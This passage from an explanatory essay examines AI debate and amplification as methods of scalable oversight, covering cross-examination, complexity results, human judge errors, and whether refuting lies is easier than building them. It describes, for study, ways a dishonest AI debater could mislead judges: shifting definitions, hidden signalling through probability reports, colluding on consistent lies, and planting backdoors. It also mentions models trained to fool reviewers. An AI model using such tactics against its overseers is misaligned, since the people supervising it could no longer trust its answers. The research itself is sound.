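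If a random draw decides which debater picks the next topic, a dishonest debater can loop, returning to the same unhelpful question at every opportunity, and the debate may never reach anything the judge can decide. Barnes and Christiano therefore make debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the topic. After each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to do so. If only one is willing, that debater chooses. If both are, one is selected at random, and if neither is, the debate ends.

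Suppose a debater gets 100 points for winning and loses 5 for each choice. If Alice's total is false, Bob loses 15 points for his three choices and gets 100 for winning. If her total is correct, he loses the 15 points and the debate. Without these deductions, a debater defending a wrong answer could aim for a draw, and Barnes told Filan that constant draws would make debate just as useless as losses. The deductions favour the honest debater only because that debater knows where the flaw is; an honest debater who is guessing loses the same number of points and usually finds nothing.

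Probabilities cause a different problem. Suppose a certain kind of claim is true 98% of the time. An honest debater says 98%, and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge favours whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100. Barnes and Christiano instead score how strongly the outcomes favour one debater's probabilities over the other's. If the score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, then over a hundred such claims the dishonest debater gains about 2 points relative to the honest one on the 98 true claims and loses about 10.6 on the two false ones.

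Debaters also have to take account of earlier answers when they give a probability. Bob may know that two of Alice's claims can't both be true but not know which is false. If he gives each a probability of 50%, it looks as if there is a 25% chance that both are true. Under the revised rules, he can give the first claim 50% and then, assuming the first is true, give the second 0%.

### Questioning a saved copy

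The most important change deals with shifting definitions. Barnes and colleagues illustrate it with a debate about how many primes there are up to 20. There are eight, but the dishonest debater claims nine, and a round later claims five up to 10, where there are four. The debater then claims that there are two primes "between 5 and 10", which makes five when added to the three primes up to 5 (2, 3 and 5).

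The word "between" is ambiguous. If it includes 5, there are two such primes, 5 and 7, but the total counts 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the two ranges don't overlap, but the second contains only one prime. Alice can say she meant to include 5 when Bob disputes the count, and to exclude it when he disputes the addition. Bob could explain this to the judge in a case this simple, but in the physics debates the explanation often took more space or attention than the judge could spare.

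Barnes first considered having debaters list everything they might later want to claim, but the list would be far too long. Cross-examination removes the need for one. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater, which the opponent can question later. The copy has no information about which part of the argument has since been attacked. Bob asks the saved Alice several times whether "between" includes 5. If the answers agree, he disputes whichever part of the argument is wrong under that definition. If they vary, he shows the judge the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the answers that a debater chooses to quote.

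The method relies on questioning a saved copy of a debater, which developers can do with a model but not with a person. Human debaters had to approximate this, for example by replaying the debate from an earlier round whenever an answer was surprising. The method works best if Bob can predict the saved Alice's answers, which is plausible if both are copies of one model.

The 2018 paper already contained evidence that commitment matters. Irving and colleagues showed a handwritten digit to two game-playing programs, which took turns revealing pixels, six in total, to an image classifier acting as the judge. The honest program argued for the correct digit, and the dishonest one argued against it. The honest program won 88.9% of games when its opponent had to name a wrong digit at the start, but only 74.4% when its opponent named none and won if the judge chose any wrong digit. With four pixels,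 the honest program's share fell from 85.2% to 59.7%. The dishonest program had nine wrong digits to choose from in both versions, so its advantage came from being able to change its claim during the game. Revealing pixels is very different from arguing in words, but a vague definition gives a debater the same advantage.

Cross-examination rewards a dishonest debater for giving answers that its opponent can't predict but that match those of its own saved copies, even though the opponent is a copy of the same model. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players. Teammates have no secret way to coordinate, and they lose unless they make the same move. Barnes and colleagues think such a game has no equilibrium, a point at which neither side could gain by changing strategy. If so, training might never settle down, and the theoretical case for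 debate applies only when it does.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

In theory, cross-examination extends the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in at most exponentially many steps, meaning 2 to the power of some polynomial in the length of the question. The proof may also be exponentially long. NEXP contains PSPACE, and most computer scientists believe it is larger.

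Ordinary debate gets stuck on such problems because Alice has to state the contents of the memory at each midpoint. If the contents are too long for the judge to read, she can only describe them, and a huge number of possible contents may fit her description. Some follow correctly from the start of the computation, and others lead to the result she claims, but none does both. As with "between", she can interpret her description in whichever way defends the half that Bob attacks.

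With cross-examination, Bob can ask a copy of Alice, saved at the start of the debate, for any single bit of the memory at any point in the computation. If the copy has a settled answer for every bit, Alice has in effect committed to one complete record of the computation, including an exponentially long proof, without anyone writing it down. Bob narrows the dispute to a single step where the record breaks the rules, and that step involves few enough bits for the judge to read. If Alice then gives a different value for one of those bits, Bob asks the saved copy about it several times and quotes an answer that contradicts her.

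Barnes and Christiano say that this result, like the one for PSPACE, requires debaters with unlimited computing power. They had hoped that real models would manage without it by representing large problems compactly and unpacking only the parts a judge needed to see. By the end of 2020, they considered this hope too optimistic. Bob can use a saved copy to find out exactly what Alice means by each of a million claims, but he still has to work out which one is false.

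## What each method assumes about people, models and questions

In amplification, the person who asks the subquestions thinks of the splits in a claim tree, while in debate, the debaters do. In a reply to Abram Demski's essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this difference to define two versions of the factored cognition hypothesis.

- In the strong version, a person can either answer any question correctly or split it into subquestions and combine their answers into a correct one.
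- In the weak version, every question with a correct answer has a claim tree supporting that answer. A person can verify each leaf, and can verify each higher claim if its subclaims are correct. The person never accepts a wrong claim whose subclaims are all correct.

Suppose a delivery manager asks whether a van can make a round trip through 20 towns in under 900 kilometres. If someone hands her a route that works, she can look up the 20 distances and add them, so she can verify a "yes" with a small tree of questions. Finding the route is much harder, because there are about 60 million billion possible round trips. If she asks, for each of the other 19 towns, what the shortest trip that goes there first is, and the people below her split those questions further, they spread the same search over an enormous tree.

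Whether the weak version implies the strong one depends on how much computation one allows. Shah notes that it might seem to, since a person could search through every possible tree.

### Who has to find the tree

Amplification needs the strong version because it trains the model to imitate the answer a person reaches by asking subquestions. If the person asks unhelpful subquestions, the model learns to imitate a poor answer, even if it answered each subquestion correctly. HCH, the imagined tree of copies of one person, also needs the strong version, because the tree doesn't include any way of splitting a question that this person would never think of.

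The weak version is enough for debate if the debaters can find the tree. Shah argues that if an honest debater states the subclaims from a finite tree, and the opponent has to concede or dispute one of them each time, the debate ends with a concession or at a leaf that supports the honest debater. No other strategy can do better than always winning, so honesty is an equilibrium.

Debate therefore requires less of people and more of models. It also assumes that every question has a verifiable tree with no more levels than the debate can have rounds, which Shah presumes is false.

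Demski noticed that the argument also needs a rule about what the opponent may say. Suppose the honest debater claims that 2 + 2 is 4 and gives correct subclaims. The opponent ignores them and argues that 2 + 3 is 6, so 2 + 2 must be one less, which is 5. If the debate moves on to that argument, the opponent can defend it with another of the same kind, and so on until time runs out. Shah prefers rules that make each side attack the other's subclaims. If the dishonest debater could still steer the debate toward its own endless argument, Shah would have the debate explore both sides' arguments, which would take twice the work.

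Geoffrey Irving, lead author on the 2018 debate proposal, sees a similar difference between the methods. A person may find it hard to ask the subquestion that reveals a flaw in an amplification tree, whereas a debater has a reason to look for it. But amplification trains a model by imitation and doesn't reward one model for beating another. Irving says that neither he nor Paul Christiano is happy relying much on this advantage.

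In the table below, amplification represents task decomposition.

| | Amplification | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the split | The person asking the subquestions, or a model trained to imitate that person | The debaters |
| Who bears the cost of the search | The person, who has to think of useful subquestions | The debaters, who have to find a tree for a true answer or the flaw in a false one |
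| What the judge must do | Ask subquestions and combine the answers | Check one set of subclaims at each level, then decide one leaf |
| Complexity class in the ideal case | EXP, or R if messages can point to texts of any length | PSPACE, or NEXP with cross-examination |
| What happens if the assumption fails | The model learns a wrong or incomplete answer, and no opponent has a reason to expose it | A true answer loses because nobody finds its tree, or a false one wins because nobody finds the flaw |

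The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger assigned these methods to complexity classes. His *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* put both amplification and ordinary debate in PSPACE. Soon afterwards, his *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020) proved that amplification reaches at least EXP, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in at most exponentially many steps. The same result holds for recursive reward modelling. EXP contains PSPACE and is contained in NEXP.

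In the proof, a person works backwards through a long computation. To find out what the computer is doing at a given step, the person asks about its state one step earlier and about a few memory cells, then works out what happens next. Copies of the person answer those questions the same way, back to the first step, which they can read off from the original question. A computation might have 2^100 steps, but a step number has at most 31 digits, so every question stays short. Nobody has to state the contents of the whole memory, a requirement that limits ordinary debate. With pointers, a person can also pass on texts too long to read, and amplification can then solve any problem in R, the class of all yes-or-no problems that some program always answers eventually.

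These results are a poor reason to prefer amplification because, like the results for debate, they assume optimal play and a person who can reliably solve every problem in P. A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* objected that people don't fit such classes. He can solve small logic puzzles of a kind that is very hard in general, but he can't multiply a trillion numbers, even though that problem is in P. The classes describe how difficulty grows with the size of a problem, while a person has limited time and attention.

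### When people are wrong in a predictable way

Both methods also depend on people judging the smallest subquestions correctly. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), which proposes a newer debate protocol, Irving describes amplification and debate as ways to speed up one large computation in which people would follow every branch. If people make systematic errors, the full computation may give an unsafe answer, and a faster method that matched it perfectly would give the same answer.

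Suppose invoice 6 has $260 printed on the front and a $100 discount on the back, and people never turn invoices over. Full decomposition then gives a total of $1,150 instead of $1,050. In a debate, Bob correctly disputes invoice 6, the judge reads only the front, and Alice wins with the same wrong total.

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) proposes a partial remedy. He assumes that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, though nobody knows which ones. Bob may choose up to this fraction of the questions and replace the judge's answers to them with any he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives this much error.

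If there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, Bob can replace ten answers. If eight of the questions are about the invoices, he can change every amount and defeat even a true total. Alice needs evidence with more redundancy. With 21 independent records of the total, for example, at least 11 would still support her after Bob changed ten. The rule improves soundness but reduces completeness, because true claims that depend on a few human answers can no longer win.

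Wei Dai worried in a comment that this might exclude too much. The answers relevant to a particular question may be a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so Bob could replace all of them. Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε without known correct answers to compare with. Irving replied that larger teams with more time and expertise can sometimes provide better answers. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress, then lower it a little. He admits that this isn't a great option. It sets ε by what the system can tolerate rather than by how often people are wrong.

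People's accuracy also depends on which questions are counted. They might answer 99% of ordinary questions correctly, but trained debaters could steer debates towards strange questions that people mostly get wrong. Developers can see which questions the debaters ask, but they would still have to assume that people answer most of those correctly.

Redundant evidence helps only if it is independent. Twenty-one records copied from the same mistaken ledger provide no more evidence than one. Human errors can also be correlated, because people who overlook the back of one invoice will overlook it on the others. Bowkis and colleagues warn that neither recursive reward modelling nor debate combines correlated evidence well, which seems to be a more serious obstacle than choosing ε.

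A debater can argue for the correct verdict and still influence what else the judge believes. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, imagine a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that it is by choosing evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about. In their mathematical model, a debater reports a probability in each round and shifts it slightly to convey hidden information. Small shifts hardly affect its chance of winning, but the information they convey adds up over the rounds. An opponent can catch smaller shifts by challenging the average over many rounds instead of a single round. Averaging over 100 rounds exposes shifts about a tenth as large, but the judge has to do more work. The results are theoretical and cover only debate. A model that answers subquestions in amplification also has some choice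 about what to mention, so the problem may well be more general.

### Debate without claim trees

Irving's rule takes the judge's errors as given. Demski assumes that people can correct an error if someone explains it well enough, so Bob could tell the judge to look at the back of invoice 6. Demski's example is a person who, without checking the distance, approves any travel route that an AI calls "peaceful" or "democratic". If the person hears only one statement, the most appealing description wins, but a second debater could point out that the route is far too long.

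An explanation that shows the judge why a proposal or an argument is bad is called a defeater. Demski's case for debate has three parts:

1. Every sufficiently bad proposal has a defeater. This comes from a hypothesis by Stuart Armstrong, who suggested that if an outcome violates people's values, there is some way to explain to them how. A person with a reliable source of defeaters could therefore avoid the worst proposals.
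2. Every bad defeater has a defeater too. This is necessary because an AI trained only to criticise would learn to make convincing objections to anything, and developers have no list of genuine defeaters to train it on.
3. If the rules make it costly to use an argument that has a defeater, honesty can be an equilibrium. A debater who expects an honest opponent to expose every bad argument does better by conceding than by lying.

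None of this requires a claim tree. But a commenter pointed out a gap in the first two premises. Even if a flaw has a simple description, the person still has to see that the description applies to the argument.

To make conceding worthwhile, Demski scores each turn separately. The judge evaluates the latest statement as if nobody will refute it. A debater gets 1 point for a defeater that seems decisive and nothing for conceding or for an unconvincing reply. The debater whose argument was defeated loses 2 points. In his example, a person who has found $100 asks how to spend it. The first AI suggests a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move somewhere that doesn't allow pets, and suggests doughnuts for colleagues instead. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious for doughnuts, and the second concedes. Each AI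 ends with −1 point, but the second would have had 0 if it had conceded immediately.

The loss has to be larger than the gain because the debate may end before anyone answers a lie. Suppose the debate has a 10% chance of ending after each turn, and an honest opponent will refute the lie if it continues. With a loss of 1 point, a convincing lie is worth 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 points on average, so lying is better than conceding. With a loss of 2 points, it is worth 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 points.

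Vojtech Kovarik, whose analysis of debate is otherwise similar, thinks the game has to stay zero-sum. Pointing out a flaw might raise a debater's chance of winning by 5% but have a 10% chance of confusing the judge. If both debaters lose when the judge is confused, the debater may keep quiet. Demski accepts that debaters might also cooperate like this in his version, unless they are already at the honest equilibrium.

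He had other doubts about reaching that equilibrium. Any argument, even a true one, might have a fake defeater that convinces the judge at first. A debater who isn't sure the opponent is honest may then give up early to avoid losing 2 points. Honest debaters also concede early, so developers couldn't easily tell the two situations apart. Short debates would also give the models little practice at refuting lies.

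Shah showed how this could reward lying. Suppose the first debater tells a lie, and the second knows the refutation but expects the first to answer it with another lie. The second debater gains 1 point for refuting the first lie, but then loses 2 if the liar's reply is convincing. It should therefore speak up only if the chance of a convincing reply is less than 50%. Demski agreed that this was a serious problem.

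Demski conceded that his scoring helps only under rather strange assumptions. He meant it to stop a dishonest debater from arguing forever, but if that debater can always find another convincing reply, the judge can't tell honest debates from dishonest ones under any scoring rule. Shah withdrew his claim that Demski's premises imply the weak factored cognition hypothesis. Demski's counterexample was the question of what Plato had for lunch two days before he met Socrates. "Fish" might be the correct answer, but no tree of arguments could establish it. Shah replied that people should want an AI to answer that nobody can know. But a question might also have an answer that HCH could work out but that no debater in Demski's game could justify to the judge.

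They still disagreed about what to assume in place of a claim tree. Shah argued that at least some honest arguments must have no convincing defeater, since otherwise nothing in the game distinguishes honesty from dishonesty. Demski was reluctant to assume this because he suspected that a sufficiently intelligent adversary could find a convincing objection to anything. He hoped only that honest defeaters are easier to find during training. Shah agreed that such a difference could lead to honest debaters in practice. Demski thought it would be hard to become confident that the difference exists, and he was somewhat less convinced by debate after making the assumption explicit.

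## Is a false argument easier to refute than to build?

Demski and Shah both came to hope that honest objections have some advantage over dishonest ones. Irving and colleagues had a similar hope when they proposed debate, claiming that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They called this an empirical claim, so it may hold for some questions and judges but not others.

People often defend debate by saying that checking is easier than creating, but this claim can mean at least four things, and only one of them is about debate.

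### Four claims about checking

The best-known claim is that checking a solution is easier than finding one. The delivery manager can check that a proposed round trip is short enough by adding 20 distances, but finding such a route is much harder. Most computer scientists believe a version of this claim, that NP is larger than P. But the claim only covers answers that come with something to check. If every route is too long, no single route proves it, and nobody knows a form of proof for such "no" answers that is always quick to check.

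Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argues more broadly in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that in most areas of life, judging an answer is easier than producing it, even when the answer comes without a proof. Football fans can see who is winning without being able to play well, and customers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. He also gives exceptions. A signature takes a second to write, but other people find it hard to tell from a forgery. Without expensive laboratory equipment, buyers can't tell whether a nutritional supplement contains what the label promises, and many supplements don't.

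Wentworth, who doubts that people can divide up hard problems, also doubts that checking is generally easier than generating. His example in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* is a program that halts, meaning that it eventually finishes. Writing one is easy, but no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it halts. He thinks people draw the wrong lesson from P and NP, because NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check.

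A commenter replied that a customer who asks for a program that halts can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt. Similarly, a twelve-inch pile of sand is obviously more than six inches tall, and only a pile very close to six inches, such as 6.0000001, is hard to judge. Wentworth answered that this works less well against an adversary, who will look for cases that seem obvious but aren't. He said that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one carried a death sentence. The commenter replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that rule either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching a problem.

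How large that chance has to be depends on what happens to the problems reviewers miss. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* objects that training an AI to impress reviewers also rewards it for fooling them, as happened in the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues.

Some of this disagreement is about whether checking is easy, which is a stronger claim than that checking is easier than creating. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth considers household purchases such as a keyboard and a refrigerator, which may have unnoticed flaws if buyers are bad at checking quality. But a buyer who overlooks a flaw in a refrigerator would still find it much harder to build a better one than to spot the flaw.

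Another claim is that naming a flaw is easier than judging whether there is one. Someone who happens to open invoice 6 can name its error immediately, but confirming that all eight invoices are correct requires opening every one. For other arguments, it is easier to tell that there is a flaw than to name it. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that a security company published as a code-breaking challenge. A quick test proves that it is the product of smaller numbers, but finding those numbers would take far too long with the best known methods. Barnes and Christiano imagine a debater who claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but nobody can say which.

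Debate relies on the claim that refuting a lie is easier than lying well. Irving and colleagues tried this in a game where two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and a judge doesn't. The players can say anything and draw rectangles to mark locations, but each may reveal only one pixel. Suppose Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle is centred on the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to defend "dog", says that the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that a blade of grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob has to make his story fit more and more of the picture, until they disagree about the colour of one pixel and Alice reveals it. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie, but they played only informally and published no results.

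In their other game, with handwritten digits, some lies were much easier to defend. Successful lies were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9, for example that a 5 was an 8. The obvious refutation is to show a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, but the rules let the programs reveal only pixels with ink on them. How hard it is to refute a lie depends partly on what the rules let a debater show.

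### The argument for debate in four premises

The case for debate needs more than one kind of advantage:

1. Every argument for a false answer has a flaw.
2. The opponent can find the flaw at a cost comparable to that of building the argument.
3. The opponent can show the flaw to the judge.
4. A dishonest opponent can't make a true argument look flawed as cheaply.

If the first three premises hold, a false answer loses, so debate is sound. The last premise is necessary for completeness, because a true answer can win only if it survives the attacks on it. Obfuscated arguments violate the premise that the opponent can find the flaw, but the other premises can fail even when the opponent knows exactly what is wrong.

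### False answers without false statements

If an argument starts from true statements and every step is valid, its conclusion is true. A strictly logical argument for a false answer therefore has to contain a mistake somewhere, as Alice's false total did.

Most arguments about the world aren't strictly logical. Suppose a witness who is right 99% of the time says that a car was blue, but it was actually green. "The witness is very reliable, so the car was probably blue" is a reasonable argument for a false answer. If the debaters know nothing else about the car, they have no flaw to find, and the debate can at best favour the answer with the best evidence. If one of them has seen a photograph of the car, the argument is flawed because it leaves the photograph out. The premise is more plausible if it covers only answers that a debater knows to be false, and if leaving out important evidence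 counts as a flaw.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied debates where every flaw is of this kind. In their model, two debaters know all the facts and take turns revealing them to a judge, who can take in only N facts from each. The debaters never state a false fact, because the judge could check it and penalise the liar. The judge updates correctly on each new fact, except that she ignores that the debaters chose which facts to reveal.

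If the answer depends on at most N facts, the honest debater can reveal them all and the judge reaches the right answer, but with even one more fact, the judge can be completely wrong.

For example, suppose the judge starts with even odds and there are twelve independent facts. Ten of them each double the odds that Alice is right, and the other two each multiply the odds that Bob is right by eight. Together, the facts favour Alice by 1,024 to 64, or 16 to 1. If each debater can reveal only two facts, Alice multiplies her odds by 4 and Bob multiplies his by 64, so the judge favours Bob by 16 to 1. Bob misleads the judge without saying anything false, because Alice cannot reveal her other eight facts.

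Alice would do better if she could summarise her evidence by saying that ten facts favour her and each doubles the odds, leaving Bob to dispute any one of them. Irving and colleagues suggest this method, and think it works perfectly when a simple operation such as addition combines the evidence, but perhaps not in general. Kovařík and Carey's debaters can't make such summaries, and Kovařík and Carey say this ability seems critical to debate's success. Their results are a warning more about debates where each side just lists its best points than about debates that follow a claim tree.

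### Whether the judge can see the flaw

Wentworth and the same commenter also disagreed about whether people can recognise a flaw when somebody points it out. The commenter's best example is computer security. It is extremely hard to tell whether a program has a security hole, because an attacker can put one anywhere in the code, but a correct claim that a hole exists in a particular place is usually easy to verify. The commenter had looked at entries from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once somebody explained it.

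Wentworth considers this weak evidence, because if people sometimes can't recognise a flaw even after an explanation, they won't recognise the counterexample either. The unreliability of juries suggests to him that jurors can miss a real flaw in one side's case even after the other side's lawyer points it out. Another commenter objects that jurors may have misunderstood the legal standard or chosen to ignore it, so their mistakes don't show that they couldn't follow the lawyers.

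The first commenter had a better answer to the problem of invisible counterexamples. If such flaws exist, there should also be flaws that people recognise only after one, ten or a hundred hours of explanation. Researchers could look for these in areas where the truth eventually comes out. For example, if Alice claims that a program has a security hole and nobody can follow her reasoning, she can prove it by breaking in. This seems right, and it makes the premise testable. The commenter hadn't seen any attacks that took much time or expertise to recognise, but that is one person's experience with one kind of flaw.

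Such a demonstration is possible only if somebody can safely run the program. Leike points out that this may not be possible if people suspect that an AI has hidden harmful code in it. It might then be easier to rewrite the program from scratch than to find the hidden flaw. He also mentions that someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a secret signal sets off) in a model. A reviewer who has never heard of this kind of attack will miss it. In a debate, the opponent could tell her about it, but she would have to decide whether to believe that it exists.

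Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob says the lemma follows from an earlier theorem, and they narrow the dispute until it concerns one small inference. The judge may not know what a "forgetful functor" is, but she can work out that there is only one "free functor" if both debaters agree that there is only one forgetful functor, that it has only one "left adjoint", and that the free functor is that left adjoint. Irving and colleagues expected this example to make readers uneasy, and they leave open whether people can judge arguments full of words they don't understand.

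A judge who understands the words may still not accept the point. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and a judge may reject something that both debaters know to be true. Irving and colleagues suggest choosing people who are good at judging, giving them practice, or using a majority vote of several judges, though voting can't correct a shared mistake.

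There is good evidence that a false argument is easier to refute than to build when someone can demonstrate the flaw, as with a security hole or a misread invoice. This is much less certain when the judge has only the debaters' explanations.

### Cheap criticism helps both sides

The most serious objection to the case for debate is that both debaters build arguments and both attack them. If attacking is easy, the dishonest debater can also easily cast doubt on a true argument. An advantage of attack over defence therefore doesn't by itself favour the truth.

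Suppose that half of the arguments a judge hears are true and half are false, and that somebody criticises each one. Honest criticism of a false argument convinces the judge with probability t, and dishonest criticism of a true argument convinces her with probability f. If she rejects an argument whenever the criticism convinces her, her accuracy is

½ + (t − f)/2

| Honest criticism convinces her (t) | Dishonest criticism convinces her (f) | Her accuracy |
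|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 90% | 60% | 65% |
| 60% | 10% | 75% |

The judge's accuracy depends only on the difference between t and f. In the first row, honest critics expose nine out of ten false arguments, but the judge does no better than chance because dishonest critics defeat the same share of true arguments. In the last row, honest critics fail much more often, but the judge is much more accurate.

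*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), an experiment with human debaters, restates the original hypothesis as the claim that lies are easier to refute than the truth. This is better than comparing the effort of inventing a lie with the effort of refuting it. Even if a lie takes an hour to invent and a minute to refute, that difference doesn't help the judge identify the lie if a debater can also appear to refute a true argument in a minute.

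Barnes and Christiano give an example of an objection that both sides can use. The honest debater shows with a quick test that RSA-2048 is a product of smaller numbers, and says that one of the opponent's claims about X must be wrong, without knowing which. The opponent can likewise say that a step in the proof that the test works must be wrong, without saying which. If the judge can't follow the mathematics, the two objections look alike. Barnes and Christiano think that a judge might tell them apart in this case, because testing whether a number has smaller factors is much easier than finding them, but that other cases are harder.

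Even when criticism favours the truth, a lack of convincing criticism doesn't prove that an argument is true. In the last row of the table, 31% of the arguments that survive criticism are false. A participant in the discussion of Wentworth's essay asked how an AI that only points out problems could ever get people to trust that no problems are left. It can do so only if they have reason to think that the critic would have found any problem and convinced them of it, that is, that t is close to 100%.

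### How a dishonest critic can wear down the truth

Kovařík and Carey describe several ways for the dishonest side to win in their model without stating anything false. The simplest is to spend every turn on irrelevant facts. Suppose Alice truthfully claims that all eight invoices are genuine, the judge thinks each is equally likely to be genuine or forged, and Alice has time to show only four. The judge then gives her claim a probability of only 1 in 16, because four invoices are still unchecked. Bob doesn't have to create any doubt, because the judge was doubtful from the start.

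A real judge might notice that Bob never named a forged invoice, even though he had a strong incentive to find one. Kovařík and Carey's judge ignores this. A debate over a claim tree avoids the problem by making Bob say which invoice is forged, so that Alice has to show only that one. It matters that Bob can't change his choice afterwards. In the long proof example, Alice can't switch from Lemma 23.8 to another step, because she has already said that the lemma is the first mistake.

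Another tactic uses facts that look bad until somebody explains them. Suppose invoice 3 is stamped "cancelled", but a letter in another file reinstates it. Both the stamp and the letter are unlikely, so the judge doesn't consider either before the debate. When Bob reveals the stamp, she stops believing Alice, and Alice has to use a turn to show the letter. If there are many such stamps, or if each takes several facts to explain, Alice may run out of time before she can make her own case. Bob's objections are all true, so a rule against lying doesn't stop him.

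Some questions also favour whoever speaks last. Suppose the answer depends on whether the number of duplicate invoices is odd or even, and the judge thinks duplicates are rare. Each time a debater reveals one, the judge is confident that it is the last and changes her answer. Irving and colleagues say that debate isn't working if each statement still changes the judge's mind at the end, and that researchers can check for this by asking her opinion during the debate.

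Kovařík and Carey suggest another test, reversing the speaking order. If the result changes a lot, the debate probably isn't a reliable guide to the truth. Irving and colleagues report results for both orders in the digit game, where whoever went second also had the last move.

| Version of the game | Honest program wins when it goes first | Honest program wins when it goes second |
|---|---|---|
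| 4 pixels, liar can change its claim | 51.0% | 68.4% |
| 4 pixels, liar names a digit at the start | 83.8% | 86.7% |
| 6 pixels, liar can change its claim | 67.4% | 81.5% |
| 6 pixels, liar names a digit at the start | 87.4% | 90.4% |

When the dishonest program could change its claim, going second gave an advantage of 14 to 17 percentage points. When it had to commit to one digit, the advantage fell to about 3 points and the honest program won more often, as the test would predict. The test can reveal problems, but it can't rule them out, because a judge who firmly believes something false may give the same wrong verdict in either order.

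A dishonest debater may also attack a true answer by saying that nobody can know. Irving and colleagues want debaters to admit ignorance when they should, but only if they can show why the question is too hard. They concede that developers would notice if debaters always claimed ignorance, since debate would be useless, but might not notice if debaters answered confidently when they should have claimed ignorance.

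### Making false objections expensive

One reply to the objection about symmetrical roles is to give the debaters different roles. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Alice only defends and Bob only attacks. Bob can either show that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors in her subclaims, or choose a subclaim to dispute. Li and colleagues prove that if Alice's claim is true, she can win whatever Bob does.

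Bob still has a reason to attack true claims, since defeating them is the only way he can win. But the outcome of his attack doesn't depend on how persuasive he is. He has to prove that Alice's conclusion is too fragile, or the dispute continues down to a leaf that the judge decides directly. If Alice's claim is true, Bob's criticism fails as long as the judge decides leaves correctly, but some true arguments still can't win because they are too fragile.

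Separate roles also make it easier to measure how well a critic performs. When each debater both builds and attacks arguments, a win could be due to either skill. If a critic only attacks, developers can use questions with known answers to measure how often it defeats false claims and how often it defeats true ones.

Another reply is to penalise objections that fail. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski analyses his scoring rule, which gives a debater 1 point for a convincing objection and deducts 2 for a defeated argument. Under this rule, criticising a lie is worthwhile only if the criticism is more than twice as likely to convince the judge as the liar's answer is. Suppose the chances are 80% and 30%. Honest criticism then earns 0.8 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.2 points on average. A false objection to a true argument has these chances reversed and earns 0.3 − 2 × 0.8 = −1.3 points on average,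 so a debater does better to concede.

The same penalty makes things worse when the judge is less reliable. Suppose honest arguments convince her 60% of the time and dishonest ones 40%. Without a penalty, criticism would still help her a little. With it, honest criticism loses 0.2 points on average, so nobody criticises lies. Demski acknowledges that debaters can lie freely if opponents rarely find it worthwhile to object. He adds that some lies are easier to make convincing than others. A general guarantee would require even the easiest lie to be twice as hard to make convincing as the hardest true refutation.

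Under Irving and colleagues' original rule, a judge should vote against any debater whose lie the opponent exposes. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* notes that if lies are easier to refute than the truth, the best debaters will never lie under this rule. Its experiment nevertheless relaxed the rule. The original rule increases the penalty for lying, but it also makes the judge's errors more harmful, because an honest debater loses the whole debate if the judge mistakes one true statement for a lie.

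Irving and colleagues reject rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest, because developers have no independent way to recognise honesty. Two debaters rewarded for seeming honest could agree on a consistent lie, and neither would have a reason to expose it.

### What researchers have measured

Few studies measure the comparison that debate depends on, because doing so requires counting both the true and the false criticisms that convince the judge. Most count only one kind, or measure how easy answers are to judge in general.

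Leike's main evidence about research comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference where two committees independently reviewed the same papers. He estimates that writing a paper typically takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12. The committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, and on accepting the most highly rated papers 94% of the time. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike says that exceptions such as signatures matter only if they resemble the work people want to delegate, and argues that academic research, including AI safety research, doesn't resemble them.

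The 77% figure is less impressive than it looks. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would agree 62.5% of the time, mostly because each would reject most papers. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right, since both could miss the same flaws. And most people who submit papers to a conference aren't trying their hardest to hide flaws. Leike limits the conclusion to writing papers that get into NeurIPS, and warns that reviewers may find it much harder to evaluate work designed to deceive them.

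In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to point out flaws in answers. Leike reports that with this help people found 50% more flaws than they did alone, although the task wasn't hard for people and the model wasn't better at it than they were. The size of the effect surprised him, and he suspects that the people may not have been very careful, or that even weak models are good at noticing random flaws. The figure shows that a model can find flaws and explain them to people, but it doesn't measure how often the same people would have believed a false criticism of a good answer.

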